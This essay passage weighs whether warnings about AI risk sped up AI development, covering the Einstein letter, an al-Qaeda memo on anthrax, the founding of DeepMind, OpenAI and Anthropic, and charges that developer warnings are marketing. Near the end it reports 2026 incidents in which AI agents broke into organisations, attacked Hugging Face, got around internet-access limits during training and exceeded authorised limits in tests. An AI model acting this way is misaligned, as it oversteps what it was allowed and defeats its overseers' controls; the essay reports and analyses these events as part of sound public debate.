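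This is good evidence that fear of a rival can persuade a government to begin a dangerous project. Germany had a nuclear research programme but never came close to producing a bomb, so the Americans were racing against a largely imagined rival.

The evidence that the letter made the bomb arrive sooner is weaker. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital, but also mentions other efforts to push the American government into atomic research, including a report by the British MAUD Committee. The government officially moved from research to development only in 1941, two years after the letter. Without the letter, the United States might still have started its project for other reasons, only a little later.

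The letter also differs from most warnings about AI. Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to a head of state and wanted him to support the research, so the American programme was what they had asked for. The case supports the idea that distrust and state rivalry can drive development, but it provides little evidence about whether public pleas to stop building something encourage people to build it.

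### The al-Qaeda memo

A message from al-Qaeda is closer to a direct example of an attention hazard. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. He said al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which a journalist found on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

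He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. Al-Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999, a month after the message.

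Al-Zawahiri's private statement that a warning gave him the idea is a rare kind of evidence. He had no obvious reason to lie to a colleague, and his account is plausible because Cohen's demonstration made the weapon look devastating and simple. But he might have been wrong about his own group's motives. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. The warnings may only have directed an existing interest towards biological weapons.

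The warnings didn't make the weapons easy to produce. Al-Qaeda's programme began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist recruited by the group failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the group's laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion in October 2001. Because the warnings had exaggerated how simple the task was, they may even have led al-Qaeda to waste effort on a project beyond its abilities. An AI company that decides to act on a warning, by contrast, can often hire the experts and buy the computing power it needs.

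AI developers also want something different from what al-Qaeda wanted. Al-Qaeda was attracted to anthrax because it kills people, so a more frightening description made it more appealing. Developers want the power that makes AI dangerous, but hardly any of them want it to kill people. A warning will encourage them only if they expect to control that power or believe that someone worse will get it first.

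## What the founding of the AI companies shows

The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is the best historical evidence that warnings can speed up AI. The founders of all three thought that AI could be extremely dangerous, and each group expected to handle it more safely than someone else would. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, calls it a paradox that the people who claim to fear AI most are also trying especially hard to build it. *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory) says that these people are accelerating progress towards AGI.

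### DeepMind

In 2010, Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build AGI, which few investors took seriously. According to Metz and colleagues, all three were connected to Yudkowsky, and he introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel already donated to Yudkowsky's institute. He and his venture capital firm put about $2.25 million into the founders' company, DeepMind, making him its first major investor.

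The founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from AI because they understood its risks. But they also wanted its benefits, and nothing in this account suggests that a warning gave them the idea of building it. Yudkowsky helped them by introducing them to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess, so he might well have reached him without the introduction.

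A warning did bring in money from Elon Musk. About two years later, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars so people could escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. Hassabis had wanted to stay independent but decided to sell when he saw how much large companies would pay for AI researchers. The founders insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions.

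Yudkowsky is also prominent in Hagey (2025), *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Hagey introduces Yudkowsky almost immediately, according to the Washington Free Beacon's review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The book opens in November 2023 with a dinner at which Thiel warns Altman about a strain of apocalyptic thinking, according to an online summary, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*. So Thiel, who gave DeepMind its first large investment, came to see such fears as a problem for its rival OpenAI.

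### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether his start-up incubator, Y Combinator, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails includes that line in its index of exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In June, Altman suggested holding back a letter about AI regulation until the new project was under way, and Musk agreed.

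Musk's account is more personal. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues date this quarrel to a party in July 2015, two months after Altman's email, although Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it in 2013. Whichever date is right, Altman had his own reason for wanting a rival to Google.

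Their fear was partly about who would control AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015. He had invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI, but in a private email in February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of wanting one mind to rule the world. In 2017 emails that OpenAI (2024) has published, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

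Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding so that it wouldn't sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI immediately started a bidding war for researchers. On launch day in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's researchers. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Musk later told Brockman that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". These emails are unusually direct evidence that fear of a rival intensified competition.

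The founders also heard the objection that they might be making things worse. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that sharing AI research openly could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed, and they did not consider building less.

The same distrust then divided the founders. In 2017 they decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and should create a for-profit company. Musk demanded majority ownership and control. Sutskever and Brockman replied that creating a structure in which he could become a dictator was a bad idea. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at 0% without a dramatic change.

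Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Fear of Google had helped get OpenAI started, but Microsoft had a commercial reason to fund its expansion, because it wanted to build AI into its cloud computing service.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and according to DW, the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. No court has decided whether the founders sincerely believed in that mission or whether they betrayed it.

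According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), the trial revealed an industry consumed by power struggles and profit. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the real motive was power, not love of humanity. Some support for this comes from Altman, who said a few months before he co-founded OpenAI that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

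Testimony given during a lawsuit is weak evidence of what people wanted ten years earlier, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its own defence. The emails from 2015 are better evidence, because Altman and Musk wrote them in private before they fell out. They show that fear of Google was one reason for starting OpenAI, but not that the fear was necessary, since people this ambitious might have found another reason to build AI.

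### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and when that failed, they left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021, planning to build AI under very tight controls.

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had long donated to work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in the company and Google agreed to invest $2 billion. Google's lead in AI had driven Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and Google was now funding a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees.

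Anthropic has published its reasons for building a technology it considers dangerous. In its 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety", it argued that many safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them to study those problems. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic also calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

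This is close to the argument in Altman's first email to Musk, and both assume that someone else would build the technology anyway.

The argument can be correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a cautious company, whoever builds the first powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A cautious company would have only a 10 percent chance of causing one, and a one in three chance of building the AI first. If its entry doesn't affect its rivals, the overall risk falls to about 16.7 percent. But if the extra competition raises the rivals' risk to 25 percent, the overall risk returns to 20 percent. If the competition also left less time for safety research, the company would have made things worse. The company could reduce the risk by more than the example suggests if its rivals copied its precautions.

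Anthropic did once delay a release. It wrote in "Core Views" that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following year, explaining that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic's delay did not stop OpenAI from starting the rush that followed.

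### Altman's claim about Yudkowsky

In a February 2023 Twitter post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funding, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

Yudkowsky took no pride in OpenAI's founding. On a podcast in early 2023, he said that he had cried alone late at night after it was created and thought, "We will not rise above," according to the blog post *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). He had earlier blamed Musk for wrecking the growing cooperation among AI researchers by launching OpenAI. He wanted people to treat AI as a shared danger, and he thought Musk had turned it into a contest over who would own it.

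Altman knows first-hand what interested him in AGI, and the New York Times account supports what he wrote about DeepMind. But he has no special knowledge of who accelerated AGI most, and Sutskever or the engineers who made computer chips faster are at least as plausible candidates.

Altman also had an interest in making the claim. Yudkowsky was one of the best-known critics of companies like OpenAI. If he had done the most to accelerate AGI, his criticism would seem self-defeating and OpenAI would seem less responsible for the race. The blog post suggests that Altman was trolling him. The claim may still be partly true, but it would be poor evidence without the independent accounts of DeepMind's funding.

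### What was driving AI anyway

Whether the warnings accelerated AI depends on what would have happened without them. Computing was getting cheaper, and engineers were learning to use more of it at once. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that neural networks, one of the earliest ideas about AI, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware to work. (A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections.) He argued that with enough hardware, researchers would find the remaining ideas. He was asking for money to buy hardware, but results since then have largely supported him.

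The turning point came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students, one of them Sutskever, trained a neural network to recognise objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, which dropped out early. He stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were large companies that wanted the technology for their businesses, and there is no sign that any of them was acting on a warning about superintelligence.

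Google's researchers made the other crucial advance in 2017 when they invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By then, Google had far more computing power than OpenAI or Facebook. Sutskever estimated that its research group Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. Facebook's researchers had 15,000 to 20,000. Google and Facebook, which were not founded in response to warnings about AI, already had most of the hardware and many of the best ideas.

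Commercial demand became obvious after ChatGPT came out. According to Metz and colleagues, 100 million people were using it every week by December 2023. Google hurried to release a chatbot, and Google's stock was down 11 percent three months after ChatGPT's release. But this demand is not a fully independent cause of faster AI development, because OpenAI's founders had started the company partly out of fear of dangerous AI. Another company would probably have discovered the demand eventually, but it is unclear how much later.

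### Whether the warnings created these companies

There is good evidence that warnings helped create these particular companies. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to DeepMind's first major investor, Altman told Musk privately that he wanted someone to beat Google, and Amodei's group left OpenAI over how it was developing AI. Fortune (2023) also says OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind.

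The three foundings are connected, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Without DeepMind, Google might have looked less threatening to Musk and Altman, and without OpenAI, Amodei's group could not have left it to found Anthropic. Yudkowsky's introduction may have affected all three companies if it was essential to DeepMind's funding, but the case that he caused OpenAI and Anthropic is much weaker if Hassabis would have found the money anyway.

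Published warnings were only one source of the founders' fears. Yudkowsky had argued publicly that superintelligence was dangerous, and Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. But Musk's fear of Google also came from talking to Page, and Amodei's group had watched OpenAI change while they worked there. Musk and Amodei's group might have had these fears even if nobody had published a warning.

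### Whether they brought AI forward

It is harder to show that AI arrived sooner as a result. According to Alexander Berger, who helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, the scientist Michael Nielsen thought that concern about existential risk had led to DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated AI. Berger would not say whether Nielsen was right. NonZero Newsletter takes the opposite view, that no single AI company can greatly speed up or slow progress.

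ChatGPT is a good reason to doubt that. According to a Wharton article about Metz's views, Google had invented the transformer, hired Hinton and bought DeepMind, yet didn't release a comparable product first. Google launched its chatbot within months of ChatGPT, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed and had been reluctant to release a chatbot. If so, OpenAI made the race to market start earlier by however long Google would otherwise have waited. Nobody knows whether that would have been a few months or several years.

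DeepMind may have brought some research forward too. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. But their forecasts could have been wrong for other reasons. Google paid for much of the work on AlphaGo, and Sutskever reported that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google Brain for it.

These companies also hired people who could have done similar work elsewhere. Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI, so OpenAI succeeded partly with talent that Google lost. OpenAI's contribution was to bet on very large language models and then release one to everyone. The warnings therefore probably brought forward the public arrival of capable chatbots, but there is little reason to think AI would otherwise have stalled.

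### Whether they account for today's spending

The founding histories are weak evidence that warnings explain the money now going into AI. The first donors and investors included people who were afraid of AI or wanted to influence how it developed. But Thiel's $2.25 million would pay for only a tiny fraction of a modern data centre. The larger sums came from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which could all expect AI to improve their existing businesses.

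According to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), Musk and Altman agreed at the trial that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Fear can explain only part of this funding. A few wealthy people may give tens of millions of dollars because they distrust a rival, but a company that needs billions every year has to persuade investors that it can earn the money back.

Many of today's investors also have no connection with the original warnings. According to an article in the London Review of Books, the chipmaker Nvidia is worth $4.45 trillion, and the oil producer Aramco is the only one of the world's ten most valuable companies that has nothing to do with the future value of AI. Shareholders in the other nine can believe in AI's commercial future without believing that it threatens humanity.

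The warnings could still have an indirect effect on the timing of investment. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, investors might have taken longer to notice the opportunity, and some of today's spending would have come later. That effect doesn't make fear the reason investors are paying now.

### What else the warnings produced

The people who took the warnings seriously also did most of the research on how to control advanced AI. OpenAI and DeepMind hired safety researchers, who together published a method in 2017 for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers. The method advanced safety but also made the technology much easier to sell, so safety research is difficult to separate from commercial progress.

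Concern about dangerous AI also led to new organisations that test AI models. The nonprofit METR measures whether models can carry out long tasks without human help, and the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to examine the most capable models. Regulation has followed more slowly, with California passing a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such rules raise the cost of competing a little, but by far less than the threefold increase that cancelled the effect of the warning in the contest model.

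Some of this would have happened without warnings about superintelligence, because chatbots that made up facts or gave dangerous advice would have led companies to hire safety researchers and governments to write rules. But few researchers would have studied how to control an AI more capable than people until such an AI looked possible. The warnings led them to start several years earlier. If that early research turns out to be useful, the extra years could matter more than the time lost to faster AI development.

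The founders' own safeguards have a worse record. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, but Musk had no other influence over DeepMind once Google owned it. At OpenAI, Altman had planned bylaws requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023, board members tried to remove him because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors pressured them, employees threatened to leave with him, and the board backed down after five days.

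## Whether developers' warnings are marketing that feeds the race

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly out of their founders' fears about AI, but they now have products to sell and investors to satisfy. Critics say the companies' warnings have become a form of advertising. This charge combines four claims: the people who give the warnings don't believe them, the warnings attract customers and investors, companies use them to get regulation that suits them, and the warnings speed up the AI race. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a warning can bring in money even if the person giving it believes it, and a government might slow AI down in response to a warning that was insincere.

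### The critics' case

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

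Some critics dismissed the statement at once. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to start, but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

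Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, described the statement as a kind of reverse marketing. He wrote that most technology companies promise their products will change your life, whereas these companies were announcing that theirs could end it. He also objected to the comparison with pandemics, because it made the danger seem natural when the companies that signed were choosing to create it. Griffin still thought the danger was real and that people should heed the warning.

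In a *Scientific American* article that year, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers to focus on the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the article for the view that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms and serves the interests of technology companies.

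Bender has since criticised how the press decides who counts as an expert. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she thinks journalists ignore critics or label them sceptics, and too readily believe people in the industry, whether those people promise paradise or predict disaster. The article adds that the optimists and the pessimists both end up proclaiming how powerful the technology is.

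In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls developers' warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. He complains that reporters repeat estimates of a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction without asking for evidence. That criticism of the reporting is fair whether or not the people who give such estimates believe them.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

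Several of the people now accused of inventing a danger were worried about it before they had anything to sell. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* collects their early statements. In October 2013, Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in an exchange that fills 62 pages. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

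Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. The blog post says he had no business ventures in AI at the time. It omits his earlier investment in DeepMind, though he invested partly because of his worries about AI.

The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said it was "demonstrably false" that the idea of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns were decades old and he had worked in the field since long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He accepted that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly desperate, because they expected to build something frightening within a few years and wanted someone to defuse the race.

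Many researchers with no company to promote are worried too. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median estimate was 5 percent. These surveys make it hard to argue that companies invented the concern, though they don't show that the researchers are right.

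Early statements are weaker evidence about what executives say now, because a person can hold a belief for ten years and then start exaggerating it when it becomes profitable. Resignations are better evidence of current beliefs, because people who leave a company usually lose money. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

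The most widely read case came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In his posts, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's builders sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030.

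Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate language for the press and express more fear in private. If that is true, they are understating their fear in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. But nobody outside those private conversations can check his account.

He also gave up money. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares. He had worked there for four months and needed to stay for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He still had a financial interest, because he holds shares in OpenAI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out. But he accused OpenAI as well, and it is hard to see how he expected to profit.

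Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon in a public post and kept his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

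A blunder seems more likely. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. An investor might like to hear that a company's technology is extremely powerful, but not that the company doesn't know how to control it.

The evidence that the warnings are sincere is therefore good for the people who resigned and fairly good for the founders. It is weaker for claims about a particular new product, because the company has more to gain from exaggerating them. Sincere people can also be wrong about the size of the risk.

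### Whether fear attracts money

A warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking some of the highest valuations in history have to convince people that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. He jokes that an AI that could end civilisation could surely deal with your work emails. He compares Coxon's posts to an open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a halt to developing more powerful AI. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

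Other critics also think the warnings appeal to investors. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx says that stories about AI agents escaping human control generate press coverage and impress investors. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, who founded an AI education company, thinks a "ridiculous statement" about wiping out humanity has proved effective at persuading investors.

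Serazio's comparison shows that the 2023 letter did not scare investors away. It doesn't show that the letter attracted them, because in those three and a half years AI systems also became far more capable and companies began to earn substantial revenue from them. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Sales of that size give investors a reason to invest even without a warning.

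Warnings could also either attract or deter investors. Suppose investors think that a company will be worth $1 trillion if AI is merely useful and $5 trillion if it transforms the economy. If they put the chance of a transformation at 10 percent, they value the company at $1.4 trillion. A warning that raises that chance to 15 percent raises the value to $1.6 trillion. But the warning may also make investors fear that governments will ban the technology. If a ban would make the company worthless, a 12.5 percent chance of one cancels the whole gain, so in this example the warning attracts money only if investors think a ban is less likely than that.

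Warnings about extinction are also an unusual way to attract customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies have advertised AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So if warnings work as marketing, they probably work better on investors than on customers.

Cybersecurity is an exception, because a model that can break into computers can also help businesses find weaknesses in their own systems. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at hacking. Altman accused the company of using fear to market it, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

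Altman runs a competing company, and he had signed the 2023 statement that critics described in similar terms. In September 2026, OpenAI itself restricted access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such a restriction can be both good publicity and a sensible precaution. The best way to judge it is to let independent testers measure what the model can do.

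### Whether companies want rules that suit them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

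Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He had also urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

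Regulatory capture is a real possibility, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a small one. Ng adds that a company that has spent billions on its models would like governments to stop rivals from giving similar models away. But rules can also fall mainly on large companies. California's 2025 law applies only to the largest developers, so it is a poor example of a law that protects Anthropic from start-ups.

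The remarks that the companies' defenders quote to show Altman's sincerity also contain the evidence most awkward for the companies. In those remarks, from February 2015, Altman said that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Four months later, he suggested to Musk that they hold back a letter about regulation until their own AI project was under way. He evidently feared superintelligence, and he also wanted rules that would help the people he trusted to build it, a group he soon joined.

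If the warnings were meant to win binding rules that favoured the leading companies, they had achieved little in Washington by October 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), but the government instead agreed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. A critic could answer that the industry wanted a voluntary accord all along, since it lets companies look responsible without risking a penalty. That would not explain why OpenAI publicly asked for something stricter.

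### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is the critics' best evidence from the companies' conduct, because Anthropic had warned of catastrophe and still gave up its promise to pause.

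Developers who warn about AI but keep building it may still be sincere. People who feared what a careless rival would build might refuse to stop while that rival was close behind. Coxon described Anthropic this way, writing that its staff understood what was at stake but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.

Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic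 halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. Within days, OpenAI paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so in both accounts the pause followed something an AI had already done.

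OpenAI also held back twice because of what a model might do. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety rules, so it paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

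None of these pauses followed a public warning alone. Years of warnings may still have influenced them, since people who expect AI agents to escape control are more likely to treat a break-in as a serious sign than as an ordinary software fault. Ng, by contrast, calls what happened at Hugging Face a set of engineering problems to be solved, as those of early aircraft were, though he credits OpenAI with taking security more seriously.

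Coxon's warning was followed mainly by promises. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

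On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to more scrutiny, through internal controls and outside auditors, but not to a common limit on how fast they develop AI. No court can enforce the accord.

The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the promises, because shelving a major product is expensive, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares. But they are not proof, because a company whose software has broken into other people's computers might pause for fear of lawsuits, even if its leaders thought that talk of extinction was nonsense.

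### Whether the warnings feed the race

Albert Burneko, writing in Defector the day after Coxon resigned, objected mainly that nearly all the people predicting extinction carried on building AI. He found the prediction laughable when applied to today's AI, but granted that they might believe it. He thought they wanted the public to accept the technology as inevitable, so that people would argue about how to build it rather than whether to build it.

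Burneko saw the same trick in Roko's Basilisk. In both, he argued, people draw fixed conclusions about the future and then react to it as if it had already happened. He wrote that AI's alarmed insiders don't believe in a future in which humans decide together not to permit a technology that could kill them all.

The comparison fits the AI race better than it fits Roko's own argument. A sense that AI is inevitable encourages companies to race, but Roko's AI would have no reason to threaten anyone if it were going to be built anyway.

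Krueger thinks the danger is real, but he criticises executives for much the same reason as Burneko does. He told the Canadian committee that executives would like something to stop the race but generally don't believe anything can, and he called this a mistake. He proposed controlling the supply of advanced computer chips and the energy for data centres, without which no company could continue at close to the present pace.

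Burneko's claim that insiders don't want AI slowed became harder to defend after Amodei called for a slower pace that same week and Coxon suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei's proposal still fits part of Burneko's description, because it assumes that someone will build the technology, but a temporary ban fits less well.

This suggests that a warning's claims about rivals matter more than how frightening it is. The 2023 statement named no rival and called only for making the risk of extinction a global priority. But a company that says a disaster is coming and that its competitors are too careless to prevent it gives itself a reason to go faster. Coxon said people in the industry used an exaggerated fear of China or OpenAI in this way. A company could act on the same fear without ever issuing a public warning.

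### What researchers have measured

The available studies measure how warnings affect public opinion, not investment or the speed of AI development. In the largest, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Critics do make that complaint, but it is separate from the claim that warnings feed the race.

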